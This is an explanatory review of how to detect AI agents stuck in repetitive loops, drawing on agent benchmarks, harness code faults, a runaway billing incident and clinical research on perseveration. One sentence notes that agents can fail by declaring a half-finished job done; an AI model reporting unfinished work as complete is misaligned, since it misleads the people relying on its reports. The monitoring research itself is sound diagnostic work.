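# Detecting Stuck AI Agents from Narrowing Action Diversity

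## What is a perseverative loop in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. For example, an agent fixing a bug searches the code, opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests and checks what failed. Sometimes an agent gets stuck and keeps repeating an action it has already tried, with the same result, for a few steps or until the time or money runs out. Neurologists call a similar behavior in some patients with brain damage perseveration. The resemblance suggests a simple way to detect a stuck agent, by watching for when it starts repeating a small set of actions.

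*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop behind Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. A program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running the command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. It repeats these steps until the model replies without requesting a tool call, which may take hundreds of calls.

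An action is a tool call together with its arguments, such as a file name or search term, and an observation is what the call returns. A run is the sequence of actions and observations in one attempt at a task. The harness is the program around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Working out why an agent is stuck also means examining both, since the fault may lie in the model or in the information the harness gives it.

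The model's input can change a good deal during a run. The prompt grows with every action, but the model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Codex therefore compacts the conversation when it passes a set length, replacing the full record with a shorter one. The harness also determines when to end an unfinished run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual limits as a maximum number of turns, timeouts, caps on retries, and budgets. Without an effective limit, a stuck agent can continue indefinitely, but a fixed limit also cuts off an agent that is making slow progress.

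An AI agent is in a perseverative loop when it repeats earlier actions without gaining new information or making progress. This is different from what engineers call "the agent loop", the normal cycle of model, tool and result that every working agent repeats.

Plain repetition is a much weaker sign of trouble, because every agent repeats itself. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) describes a coding agent as cycling through searching, editing and executing. A long job repeats that cycle many times. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long et al., 2025) had models write whole Python libraries from a written specification and counted the tool calls of nine of the models. The file editor accounted for roughly half to two thirds of each model's calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, yet it made about 96% of its calls with three tools (the editor, the command line and a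 task list), so a check of tool names alone would make it look repetitive.

Ding and colleagues also looked at which call tends to follow which. The strong models alternated between editing code and running tests. Weaker ones alternated between listing folders and reading files, often without an edit in between. Both patterns are short cycles over a couple of tools, but an edit changes the code, so the next test can give new information, while listing a folder changes nothing.

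A single repeated action can be either a reasonable retry or a sign of perseveration. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, found repeated searches in all three of the coding agents they studied. Some repeats followed searches that had found nothing, while others followed successful searches whose results the agent had failed to act on.

### One loop, step by step

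*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes an excerpt from a run that shows the failure. The agent, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-8B, has to count the clusters of online servers on a grid. The task comes from CodeGym, a collection of programming puzzles that an agent solves by calling tools. One tool finds an online server the agent has not yet visited, and another marks a server as visited. The natural procedure is to find a server, mark it, deal with its neighbours and ask for the next one.

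Before the excerpt begins, the harness has compressed thirteen earlier turns into a summary. The agent then searches for an unvisited online server, starting from row 3, column 0, and the tool returns the coordinates 3,0. The agent does not mark that server. It does other useful work for a few turns, then repeats exactly the same search twice in a row and gets 3,0 both times. It marks the server at 3,0 only later in the run, after which the search can return a different server.

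The environment worked correctly. The tool gave the right answer all three times, because the server was still unvisited, and it returned no error message. The repeated searches were useless because the agent didn't mark the server between them. If it had done so after the first search, repeating the call would have been sensible, because it would have led to another server or shown that none remained.

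Chen and colleagues count a step as a looping action if the agent has already made the same call with the same arguments during the run and received the same observation. A repeated call that returns something new does not count. The earlier call can be any number of steps back, so the second and third searches both count as looping actions.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flags an agent that calls the same tool with the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns, and takes this to mean that the agent cannot process feedback. This rule would miss the server agent, which made only two of its searches back to back. It can also flag an agent that isn't stuck, because it ignores what the agent observes after each call. In the paper's own example, an agent typed the command "HEAD NORTH" three times. The agent was stuck if it got the same error each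 time, but not if each command took it to a new place.

A rule that looks for identical observations can also miss loops, because an agent can cycle through slightly different searches that each return new but useless text. *TIDE* (2026), a set of measures for diagnosing agents, instead defines loops by the state of the environment. When an agent leaves a state and later returns to it, the steps between form a cycle. A single cycle is not a failure. For example, an agent in a maze that walks into a dead end and back out has learned where the dead end is. Under this definition, the agent is in a loop if it then immediately walks into the same dead end again.

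Psychologists draw a similar distinction between perseveration and persistence. Perseveration is continuing or repeating a response after feedback or the goal has made it inappropriate. Persistence is continuing a course of action in pursuit of a goal while staying responsive to evidence that the action has failed. A perseverative loop is therefore one that continues even though the agent's observations so far give it reason to do something else. The term describes only behaviour and does not imply that a language model and an injured brain fail for the same reason.

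### The narrowing hypothesis

Judging whether feedback has made an action inappropriate normally requires understanding the task, such as knowing that a server needs to be marked once it is found. That is easy enough for one puzzle, but it takes a lot of work for thousands of agents on thousands of different jobs. A monitor that understood every job well enough to judge each step could nearly do the jobs itself.

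A simpler hypothesis is that a stuck agent uses fewer and fewer different actions. If an agent uses ten different actions over twenty steps, then alternates between two commands for the next twenty, something has probably changed for the worse. A reader can see this in the log without knowing what the commands are for.

The closest published statement of this idea is *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026), which proposes computing the entropy of an agent's actions from its log. This entropy is zero when every action is the same and rises as the actions spread more evenly over more kinds. The calculation needs no access to the model's weights or internal states. Arigbabu tested it on 72 synthetic runs and six real ones, all six of them successful. The tests showed that the measurements respond to the structure of a run, but not whether stuck agents score differently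 from working ones.

Arigbabu also cautions that a low reading may reflect either rigidity or an agent following a suitable procedure. Effective runs often begin with a broad search and then concentrate as the evidence comes in. This complicates the hypothesis, because an agent closing in on the answer also narrows its actions.

The server run shows a different weakness. Its useless searches were mixed with productive steps, so a count of distinct actions over a fairly long stretch would hardly have changed. If narrowing is a usable signal at all, it should work best on loops that dominate the run and less well on brief relapses like this one.

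### What "collapse" refers to

Papers on this subject often speak of diversity or entropy "collapsing", and they do not all mean the same event.

Arigbabu uses "action entropy" to mean the variety of actions the agent actually takes, which can fall. Anyone with the log can measure this behavioural entropy. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues use the same term for a different quantity, which they calculate from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text as it writes out an action. They find that the model's uncertainty about what to write next collapses, and its actions become more confident and predictable. This is policy entropy, and a monitor can compute it only with access to those probabilities.

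An agent can have low policy entropy and high behavioural entropy, or the reverse. An agent working down a checklist may be nearly certain of every step while never taking the same step twice. An agent that wavers between two equally useless commands is uncertain at each step, yet its log contains only two distinct actions. A result about confidence therefore does not necessarily apply to a method that counts actions.

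The word is also commonly used in research on training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training raises the probability of whatever earned a reward. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this can reduce variety. When training rewards an action the model already favoured, the model favours it still more, and correct but less likely alternatives become rarer. The trained model then succeeds more often on a single try but may gain less from many tries, since its attempts resemble one another. This collapse happens during training. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, so a monitor would not see this kind of fall then, although a model that training has already narrowed may well start every run with lower entropy. The candidates for an alarm during a run are therefore behavioural entropy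 and policy entropy.

### Three claims to test

The idea that narrowing action diversity is a warning sign of a stuck agent contains at least three claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that narrowing accompanies loops. For behavioural entropy, this is close to true by definition once a loop lasts long enough, since repeated actions have little variety. For confidence, it is an empirical finding. *TIDE* reports lower action entropy on loop steps than on other steps, and attributes most loops to overconfidence. But a signal that appears only together with the loop gives no advance warning, and a simple check for repeated calls with repeated results may detect the loop just as well.

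Narrowing action diversity can warn of a loop only if it starts before the loop does. Duan and colleagues report that action entropy drifts out of its normal range tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition starts. If that holds widely, a harness would have time to step in before the loop begins. However, they measured policy entropy, so their result alone is little evidence that the log by itself would give as much warning.

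The broadest claim is that narrowing predicts failure across tasks, whether or not the agent loops. In some settings, runs with loops do fail more often. When Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym with compressed histories, it failed 85% of the runs that contained a loop and 68% of those that didn't, so even a perfect loop detector would have missed many failures. Agents can fail without repeating themselves, for instance by declaring a half-finished job done. The link between loops and failure also varies by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Chen and colleagues also ran on CodeGym, failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others.

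## How often do agents get stuck repeating themselves, and why?

Published rates of looping range from almost 0% to nearly 100%. Part of that spread is real, because small models usually loop more than large ones. Much of the rest arises because some studies count looping actions while others count whole runs, and one bad step may be enough for a run to count as looping.

### What the studies count

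*TIDE* has the strictest rule, counting only actions in a cycle that the agent immediately repeats. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of one step, so an agent that walks into the same wall twice in a row is in a loop. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that are in such loops.

Researchers measured the share of actions that were loops for 17 models on five tasks. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes, loops made up 32.0% of the actions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Mistral-7B-Instruct had the highest figure in the study, 63.3% on the same task. Gemini 2.5 Pro never exceeded 0.2% on any task.

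How often an agent loops also depends on the task. Qwen3-4B-Instruct looped in 36.7% of its actions in WebShop, a simulated online shop, but in only 0.3% in ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text. *TIDE* reports that larger models loop less, which is usually but not always true within a model family. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct looped slightly more in FrozenLake than its smaller relative did (37.7%). The much larger gpt-oss-120b hardly looped on the three puzzles, where the agent can see everything it needs, but looped in more than 9% of its actions in both ALFWorld and WebShop, where it has to find information.

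Chen and colleagues count exact repeats from any point in the run and report the share of runs with at least one. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its CodeGym runs when given its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness summarised all but the latest messages once the history passed about 4,096 tokens (the word fragments models process). Looping actions made up 6.6% and 24.8% of all actions in those two settings, so the rate for the full-history runs is 29% or 7% depending on whether runs or actions are counted.

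Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, still looped in 21.3% of runs with the full history and in 34.3% with summaries. The tasks and the rule both differ from those used for Gemini 2.5, so these rates don't show that later Gemini models got worse. The two rules give different results even on the server example above, where *TIDE* would count only the last of the three searches. Reported rates can vary widely. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B, working from summaries, repeated itself at least once in 55.2% of runs, according to that benchmark's own repeat detector.

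The rate is even higher under a looser rule. With the full history, 75.7% of Qwen3-8B's CodeGym runs contained a near-duplicate, meaning a call to the same tool with different arguments that either returned an identical result or differed only by a small edit.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which government AI institutes had two unnamed models solve computer security puzzles. Model F made three identical calls in a row, the test for repetition described in the previous section, in 12.4% of its runs, and Model E did so in 28.9%. The testers also found stagnant reasoning, where more than 75% of the text overlaps between one step of the agent's written reasoning and the next, in 3.6% of Model F's runs and 55.3% of Model E's.

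In one of Model E's runs, the agent wrote that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls, then repeated the message word for word on the next turn.

The testers attribute Model E's repeated actions to its repeated reasoning, but the two don't always occur together. Model F repeated its actions more often than its reasoning, and at least a quarter of Model E's runs had stagnant reasoning without three identical calls in a row. Some of that gap comes from the different thresholds, because two similar steps count as stagnant reasoning, while the rule for actions requires three identical calls.

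| Source | What counts as repetition | Unit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TIDE* | A cycle repeated at once, ending in the same state | Actions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.2% at most; Qwen3-4B-Instruct in FrozenLake, 32.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Any earlier call repeated with the same result | Runs | Gemini 3.1 Pro with full history, 21.3%; Qwen3-8B with summaries, 57.3% |
| Seah and colleagues | The same call on three or more turns in a row | Runs | Model F, 12.4%; Model E, 28.9% |
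| Seah and colleagues | Over 75% text overlap between consecutive reasoning steps | Runs | Model F, 3.6%; Model E, 55.3% |

Stronger models have since appeared, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the best agents loop today. They are more useful for comparing conditions within a study.

### What loops cost

In all six models that Chen and colleagues compared, runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one. The average failure rates were 59.5% and 33.4%. The relative gap was widest for the stronger models. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, failed 12.8% of its loop-free runs and 41.4% of its looping ones. Looping runs also tended to cost more. Qwen3-8B's looping runs took about ten more actions and produced about 11,000 more tokens of transcript than its loop-free runs.

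Task difficulty could cause both the looping and the failure, so this does not prove that loops cause failure. A hard task takes more steps, and a longer run has more chances to loop. The risk at each step also rises as the run goes on. When Qwen3-8B worked from summaries, 4.1% of its first five steps were looping actions, compared with 42.8% of steps 16 to 20.

A better test is to remove the loops and see whether success improves. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid them, the share of looping runs fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same method raised success by about seven points in two larger Qwen models, but the reduction in looping may not explain all of that gain, because the training also changed other behaviour, including how soon the agent gave its answer. When a filter blocked repeated calls, Qwen3-8B kept proposing them,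 and its success rate was 25.3%. For this small model, at least, looping seems to be more a symptom of being unable to solve the task than the cause of failure.

The link between repetition and failure also depends on the type of repetition. Among Qwen3-8B's full-history runs, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high when the run contained an exact loop. They were 2.00 times as high when the agent repeated a call and received something new, which Chen and colleagues call a productive repeat. Near-duplicates were more common in the runs that succeeded. A detector that checks only for exact loops would therefore miss productive repeats, which had a stronger link with failure in these runs.

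In the security tests, Model E repeated itself more than Model F but solved more of the puzzles in the easier set, 67.5% against 56.5% with the standard prompt. Model F quit in about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E quit in fewer than 10%, so a low loop rate can result from giving up early.

On the harder set of puzzles, Model E persisted until it had used its whole token allowance in about 81% of the runs it failed. Doubling the allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly increased its success rate.

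The cost can be much larger in a deployed system. Churchill (2026), whose company runs its own agents, describes the case of an accounting agent at an unnamed financial company in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. Churchill attributes the case to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security business. Pogorelec (2026) covered it for the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

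The agent was reconciling anomalies in a ledger and had read and write access to the company's billing databases. When it found a corrupted empty value, it called a formatting tool, but the tool failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, over four a second, at roughly three dollars each. It also disrupted live transactions, and no attacker was involved.

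Churchill does not describe the individual calls. The agent may have repeated one call 15,000 times or tried thousands of slightly different corrections. Measured action diversity would differ greatly between those two runs, but the call rate would have looked alarming in both.

### Forgetting

The best evidence about causes concerns agents that lose the record of what they have done. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from 253 CodeGym tasks, each ending at a point where the harness had compressed the history and Qwen3-8B was about to choose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the agent's latest completed call and its result and one without, and had the model choose its next action eight times from each.

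The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of the samples with the record in place and in 48.8% without it. Since the researchers changed only the record, this is evidence that its absence caused the increase, though only for one small model and for repeats of its most recent call.

Further tests suggest that the agent needs the information in the record, not its exact wording. At 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, it repeated the looping call in 15.3% of samples with the original record and 43.3% with the record deleted. Replacing the record with a one-line statement of the action and its result worked nearly as well as keeping it (17.6%), as did giving only the returned value, without mentioning that the agent had run the call (18.9%).

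In a separate set of tests, a note that the agent had planned the call but not yet run it made almost no difference. The agent made the call 73.9% of the time with the note and 73.7% without it. This is sensible, because a planned call still needs to be run. The agent also distinguished loops from reasonable retries, trying again about half the time when an earlier attempt at the same call had returned something different, even with the full record in view.

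Forgetting explains only some of the loops, however. Chen and colleagues split the 57.3% of runs that looped with summaries into two groups. In 32.1% of all runs, every call the agent repeated had already been summarised. In the other 25.2%, the agent repeated at least one call that was still in its context word for word. The second figure is close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full history, so summarising seems to add loops caused by forgetting to a base rate that has some other cause.

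Better summaries did little to help. Agents still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs when the summaries listed every call they had made or kept a ledger of the actions they had tried. The ledger did worst, even compared with an ordinary summary. The effect of summarising also varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B looped about as often with summaries (43.7% of runs) as with its full history (44.0%).

### Repeating with the record in view

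One possible reason an agent repeats a call whose result it can still see is that each repetition makes another more likely. A language model continues the text it is given, and text that already repeats is easy to continue. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu et al., 2022) found that in ordinary text generation, a model becomes more likely to write a sentence again the more often that sentence has already appeared. The same could happen with an agent's actions, because each time it retries a failed call, it adds another copy of the call to its own prompt.

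In the deletion experiment, a record of the call made the agent much less likely to repeat it, which seems to conflict with the other finding. The two are compatible if a single record mainly informs the model, while a long row of identical records also sets a pattern for it to follow. The experiment removed one record at a time, so it cannot show at what point the second effect would outweigh the first, or whether it ever does in agents.

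Chen and colleagues made the model's choices more random, which should reduce looping if copying likely text is the main cause. They raised the temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more common in the output, and the loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3%. A penalty on repeated tokens raised it to 65.7%. Success rose by about four points in both cases, which is another reason to doubt that loops cause failure here. Each test ran once over 300 tasks with summarised histories, where forgetting accounts for many of the loops, so copying could still matter more in other setups.

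An agent may also fall back on an easy action because the right one is hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* using an artificial task in which a model has to find its way through a graph. When the step that made progress was hard to learn and an easy step led back to where the model had been, the model gave too much probability to the easy step and looped. More randomness reduced looping but did not correct the underlying mistake.

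Something similar may happen in CodeGym. Chen and colleagues looked at 250 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, and compared the probabilities it gave to the repeated call and to the action that later ended the loop. The action that ended the loop had the higher probability at 49.6% of the points, so the model favored each about equally often. This does not fit with the model being fixed on a wrong action. *TIDE*, by contrast, links most loops to overconfidence, based on its entropy measurements. Both could be right about the loops they examined, since the tasks, models and definitions differ.

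Agents that operate a computer through its screen may also get stuck because they choose the right button but click in the wrong place. *TIDE* examined recorded runs from OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and found that clicks made up about half of the looping actions for four of five agents. For the fifth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share was 31.1%, and its scores dropped much less in runs with loops. *TIDE* concludes that inaccurate clicking is the bottleneck. That is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of five agents, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored fairly low even in runs without loops, so its scores had less room to fall.

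Sometimes agents get stuck because of a problem in their environment. In the security tests, a scan of the transcripts flagged failed internet access in almost all of about 40 hard puzzles. An agent without internet access may get the same error from many different approaches and have no way to make progress. Repeating itself is a poor response, but a better-trained agent might only have given up sooner.

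### What training contributes

Reinforcement learning can make a model favour actions it already preferred, as the previous section explained. An agent with few alternatives left might be more likely to get stuck when its preferred action fails. Chen and colleagues point to RAGEN, a 2025 project that used reinforcement learning to train agents over many turns and found that this can trap them in repetitive reasoning.

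Loops are not inevitable, though. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and its loop ratio in *TIDE* was at most 0.1% on each of the five tasks. The choice of what to reward in training seems to matter a good deal. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using reinforcement learning with a penalty for every looping action, its loop rate fell from 57.3% to 15.0%.

Loss of variety during training is therefore a possible cause of loops, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for forgetting. Testing it properly would require measuring loops in the same model before and after training that narrowed its choices, with the same harness and tasks. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with a small Qwen model cannot show whether the loss of variety causes loops, because the models differ in size and many other ways.

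### Harness code with no effective limit

In other cases the fault lies in the program around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for paths that could call a model or a tool repeatedly without a reliable limit, and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects (about 0.7%). The count does not show how often this code actually loops indefinitely, and it leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code.

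One example is a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a blueprint for developers. Its code calls the model in a loop with no maximum number of passes. If the model returns neither a tool call nor usable text, the code adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again. This repeats for as long as the model returns neither, and each pass makes the prompt a little longer.

The agent in this example takes no actions while it is stuck, so a monitor that measured the variety of its tool calls would have nothing to measure, even as the bill for model calls went up.

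Retries are the most common pattern, accounting for 17 of the 68 faults. In a project called LiteRAG, for example, the code prompts a model for a plan. If the code can't parse the reply, it discards the error and prompts the model again, with no limit on attempts. Another 16 faults involve repeated tool calls, and 14 involve agents that exchange messages with no limit on turns.

Some projects put the limit in the wrong place. For instance, a harness may cap the number of turns in each attempt but not the number of attempts, so a second program that checks the agent's work can keep restarting the agent whenever the result is unsatisfactory. In 26 of the 68 faults, the code relies on the model's output to end the loop, so a model error can keep it running.

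These faults can also contribute to the others. In 19 cases, each pass adds to the conversation or the stored state. The growing history is then summarised sooner, and the agent may lose the records that would have kept it from repeating itself.

### Why the cause changes the trace

A forgetful agent and an overconfident one can both repeat a useless call, but their logs are likely to differ. The forgetful agent treats an old action as a new one. Its repeat comes after the harness has summarised the original, perhaps with a lot of useful work in between, so its actions over any short stretch of the run can look as varied as a healthy agent's. It might even redo a whole series of different actions after each summary.

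An overconfident agent makes the same call again even though it can still see the earlier result. Its repeats should come close together and crowd out other actions, and a diversity measure would detect that narrowing. The entropy findings in *TIDE* fit this description, but its definition includes only loops that repeat immediately, so it would mostly have caught this kind of loop anyway.

Chen and colleagues' harness gives a rough idea of how common loops caused by forgetting can be. When it summarised, it always left the six most recent messages unchanged, so the agent could still see any call it had just made. In 32.1% of runs, every call the agent repeated had already been summarised away, so none of the repeats can have been back to back. Those runs made up more than half of all looping runs in that setting, and a rule that looks for the same call several times in a row would have missed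 all of them.

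## How do clinicians tell perseveration from persistence?

Patients also repeat themselves in different ways and for different reasons, some of which are good. Clinicians therefore look at what came before the repetition, especially whether the patient had already learned that the response was wrong. Telling perseveration from persistence often takes judgement, and some criteria depend on asking the patient how the behaviour feels, which is little help with an agent.

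### Three kinds of perseveration

The German psychiatrist Clemens Neisser first used the word "perseveration" in 1895. *We Move or Are We Moved?* (Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri, 2022) describes three types that the neurologist Hugo Liepmann later proposed. In tonic perseveration, the patient can't end an action, such as holding someone's hand after shaking it. In clonic perseveration, the patient keeps repeating an action, such as drawing loop after loop when asked for one. In intentional perseveration, the patient gives an earlier response to a new stimulus.

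Researchers disagree about how to classify perseveration, but many use the three categories that Sandson and Albert proposed in 1984: continuous, recurrent and stuck-in-set.

Continuous perseveration means prolonging or repeating a behaviour without a break. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* gives the example of an examiner who claps three times and asks the patient to do the same. The patient starts correctly but may keep clapping after the third clap.

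Recurrent perseveration is the unintended return of an earlier response. A patient who has just named a cup might look at a comb and say "cup" again. *Perseveration happens!* (2007), an essay on language loss after damage to the left temporal lobe, points out that these patients often fully intend to say the right word but say the old one anyway.

In stuck-in-set perseveration, the patient keeps using a category or way of thinking after it has stopped being appropriate. The usual example is a patient who continues to sort cards by color after the task has changed to sorting by shape.

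The CodeGym agent that kept searching for the same server superficially resembles a patient with recurrent perseveration, because it went back to an old search after doing other work. An agent that sends the same command many times in a row looks more like the clapping patient, although it reads each result before choosing its next command. An agent that keeps making different edits to the wrong file is closest to stuck-in-set perseveration. Its actions may be varied, so a measure of action diversity could easily miss it.

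### The card sorting test

The standard test for stuck-in-set perseveration is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. *Brenda Milner* (Kolb, 2022) describes the version that Milner, a neuropsychologist in Montreal, used in the 1960s. The examiner lays out four key cards showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The patient places each card from a deck of 128 in front of one of the key cards.

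The examiner doesn't tell the patient whether the rule is to match by color, shape or number, and says only "correct" or "incorrect" after each placement. After ten correct placements in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning. The test ends when the patient has completed six of these rounds, called categories, or run out of cards.

Suppose the rule has just changed from color to shape, and the next card shows four green crosses. It belongs with the yellow crosses. Placing it with the green stars is a perseverative error because that would have been correct under the old rule. Placing it with the blue circles, which match it only in number, is a non-perseverative error.

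*Shared cognitive mechanisms of hypnotizability with executive functioning and information salience* defines the score this way, as the number of wrong responses that would have been right under the previous rule. Taken literally, that includes errors on the first card after a rule change, when the patient cannot yet know that the rule has changed. Kopp, Al-Hafez and Steinke (2023), in *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks*, count an error as perseverative only if the person has already received feedback that calls for a switch. Their definition is the better model for judging an agent, because repeating an action should count against the agent only after it has received feedback that the action failed.

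A patient who sorts by color for the whole test will put red cards with the red triangle, green cards with the green stars, and so on. If the colors are equally common, the patient uses all four piles equally. A patient who follows every change of rule may do the same. A measure of how widely responses are spread across the piles would then give the two patients similar scores, even though the first is stuck on one rule.

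### What Milner found

Milner's patients were having brain tissue removed to treat epilepsy, so she could test the same people before and after a known injury. *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting*, Martínez Toledo and Cuesta Torres's summary of her 1963 paper, reports that she tested 71 patients both times. Surgeons removed part of the frontal lobe in 18 of them.

The results depended on where the surgeon operated. Kolb reproduces averages from Milner's 1964 chapter. Patients who lost tissue from the dorsolateral frontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, completed 3.3 categories before surgery and 1.4 afterwards. Their errors rose from 54.9 to 73.2.

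Patients with removals further back in the brain completed 4.5 categories before surgery and 4.6 after, and their errors fell from 39.8 to 31.0. Patients with removals from the underside of the frontal lobe and the temporal lobe also changed little, completing 5.3 categories before and 4.9 after.

These figures cover all errors, so they don't show perseveration on their own. But Martínez Toledo and Cuesta Torres report that perseverative errors also rose after surgery in the dorsolateral group, while they fell in the other patients. The dorsolateral group had done worse even before the operation, so comparing each patient before and after surgery is more informative than comparing the groups.

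A poor score on the test does not establish frontal damage. *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test Performance as a Measure of Frontal Lobe Damage* (1991) compared 91 people with frontal or non-frontal damage and found no significant difference in performance between the two groups. Some people with extensive frontal damage did well, and some with intact frontal lobes failed.

In a larger study, *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel (2019) analysed 328 patients and did find an association between damage in the right prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, and more perseverative errors. Both findings can be right. Milner had already found that only some frontal removals affected test performance, so a study that groups all frontal damage together could easily miss an effect of location.

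### Keeping a rule without repeating a movement

A person who perseverates on the card test might be stuck on a rule or repeating a hand movement. Kopp and colleagues distinguished the two in three studies of about 40 healthy students each. They used only cards that matched each of three key cards on exactly one feature, so every choice revealed which rule the student was following. After each choice, the screen showed "repeat" or "switch".

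Suppose a student sorts a green card by color, choosing the green stars, and the screen shows "switch". A student who keeps sorting by color will press the same button again if the next card is also green, but a different button if it is red. If perseveration were mostly repetition of movements, students would make more errors when the next card is also green.

Students stuck with the old rule less often when that meant repeating the response than when it meant giving a different one. The rates were 5.1% and 8.1% in the first study, and 5.5% and 7.9% in the second.

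Kopp and colleagues think that repeating the exact situation reminds students that choosing the green stars with that button led to "switch" last time, which helps stop them from doing it again. A red card doesn't bring back that memory as strongly, even though the same rule is wrong.

Their further tests fit this explanation. When the researchers shuffled the key cards, the advantage appeared only if both the feature and the response would have been the same as before. It disappeared when they changed which button went with which position. In the third study, students switched hands, and the researchers concluded that the advantage depends on the choice of response as the student represents it, rather than on the muscles that carry it out.

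The differences are only two or three percentage points, and the statistical evidence in the second study barely passes the researchers' threshold for "substantial". Healthy students may also differ from patients. Still, the studies show that someone can keep following a failed rule while changing their actions, and that repeating the exact action can make the failure easier to notice. A detector that looks only for identical actions would miss the errors these students were more likely to make.

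### Persistence

The psychologist Lucy Serpell and her colleagues developed a questionnaire that treats persistence and perseveration as separate traits. *Persistence Is Multi-Trait* (Styk, Zmorzynski and Samardakiewicz, 2023) describes persistence as voluntary and largely under conscious control, and perseveration as a tendency, outside conscious control, to continue an activity when it is no longer appropriate or satisfying.

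Their example is someone who washes their hands for five minutes. That person may be pursuing a goal or may just be carrying on because they have started, and an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

The 22-item self-report questionnaire has separate scales for persistence, perseveration and perfectionism, so a person can score high on both persistence and perseveration, or low on both. It defines persistence as the ability to keep going towards a goal when the task is hard or takes a long time, and perseveration as the tendency to continue a behaviour after it has stopped being effective or rewarding. Clinical studies with the questionnaire suggest that low persistence may matter more in eating disorders than high perseveration.

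Styk and colleagues tested a Polish translation on 240 people and kept ten items. Internal consistency, or how well the answers within a scale agree, ranged from 0.62 to 0.79 out of 1 across the three scales, which is acceptable for a short questionnaire but not high. A bigger problem is that people can only report perseveration they notice, and those with the most severe form may be the least able to notice it.

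To measure perseverance without relying on self-report, Määttänen, Makkonen and colleagues (2021, *Evidence for a Behaviourally Measurable Perseverance Trait in Humans*) timed how long 54 people kept going at six unpleasant tasks. The participants held a hand in ice water, squeezed a grip trainer, watched a video in which almost nothing happened, and worked on puzzles without knowing they had no solution.

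How long someone keeps trying doesn't by itself show whether they are persisting or perseverating. Someone who spends ten minutes on an insoluble puzzle is persisting if they have no reason to think it insoluble, but another ten minutes looks more like perseveration if they have already worked out that no answer fits. Likewise, an agent without internet access may be reasonable in its first few attempts to connect.

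The link to a goal is also hard to observe. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* (Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues, 2018) defines persistence as maintaining a behaviour over time, which would include perseveration. However, it distinguishes goal-directed actions, which take account of what the outcome is currently worth and what it takes to get it, from habits, which are responses to a stimulus that take no explicit account of either.

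In principle, this gives a test, because a person pursuing a goal should change what they do if the outcome loses its value or the downsides of pursuing it grow. Researchers can make such changes more easily in animal experiments, like those described in the next section, than doctors can with patients.

### Compulsion

Compulsions look even more like perseveration than persistence does. In response to an intrusive thought, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder feels driven to repeat an act, such as washing to get rid of germs or rechecking that a door is locked. The act has a purpose, even if it is excessive.

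Doctors have to make this distinction in Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that affects movement, thinking and mood. Mühlbäck, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Psychiatrische Symptome der Huntington-Krankheit*, describe patients who ask the same question, go to the toilet or want a drink many times in a row, sometimes for hours. They suggest that the patient's awareness of the problem is probably the best way to tell perseveration from compulsion. A patient who perseverates isn't aware of it and usually isn't bothered by it, though the family may find it very hard to live with.

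*Using a Clinical Formulation to Understand Psychological Distress* notes that people with Huntington's don't always see their perseveration as abnormal or try to resist it, but that others often mistake it for obsessive-compulsive disorder. *International Guidelines for the Treatment of Huntington's Disease* states that true obsessions are not very common in these patients, while perseveration is very common in the middle and later stages.

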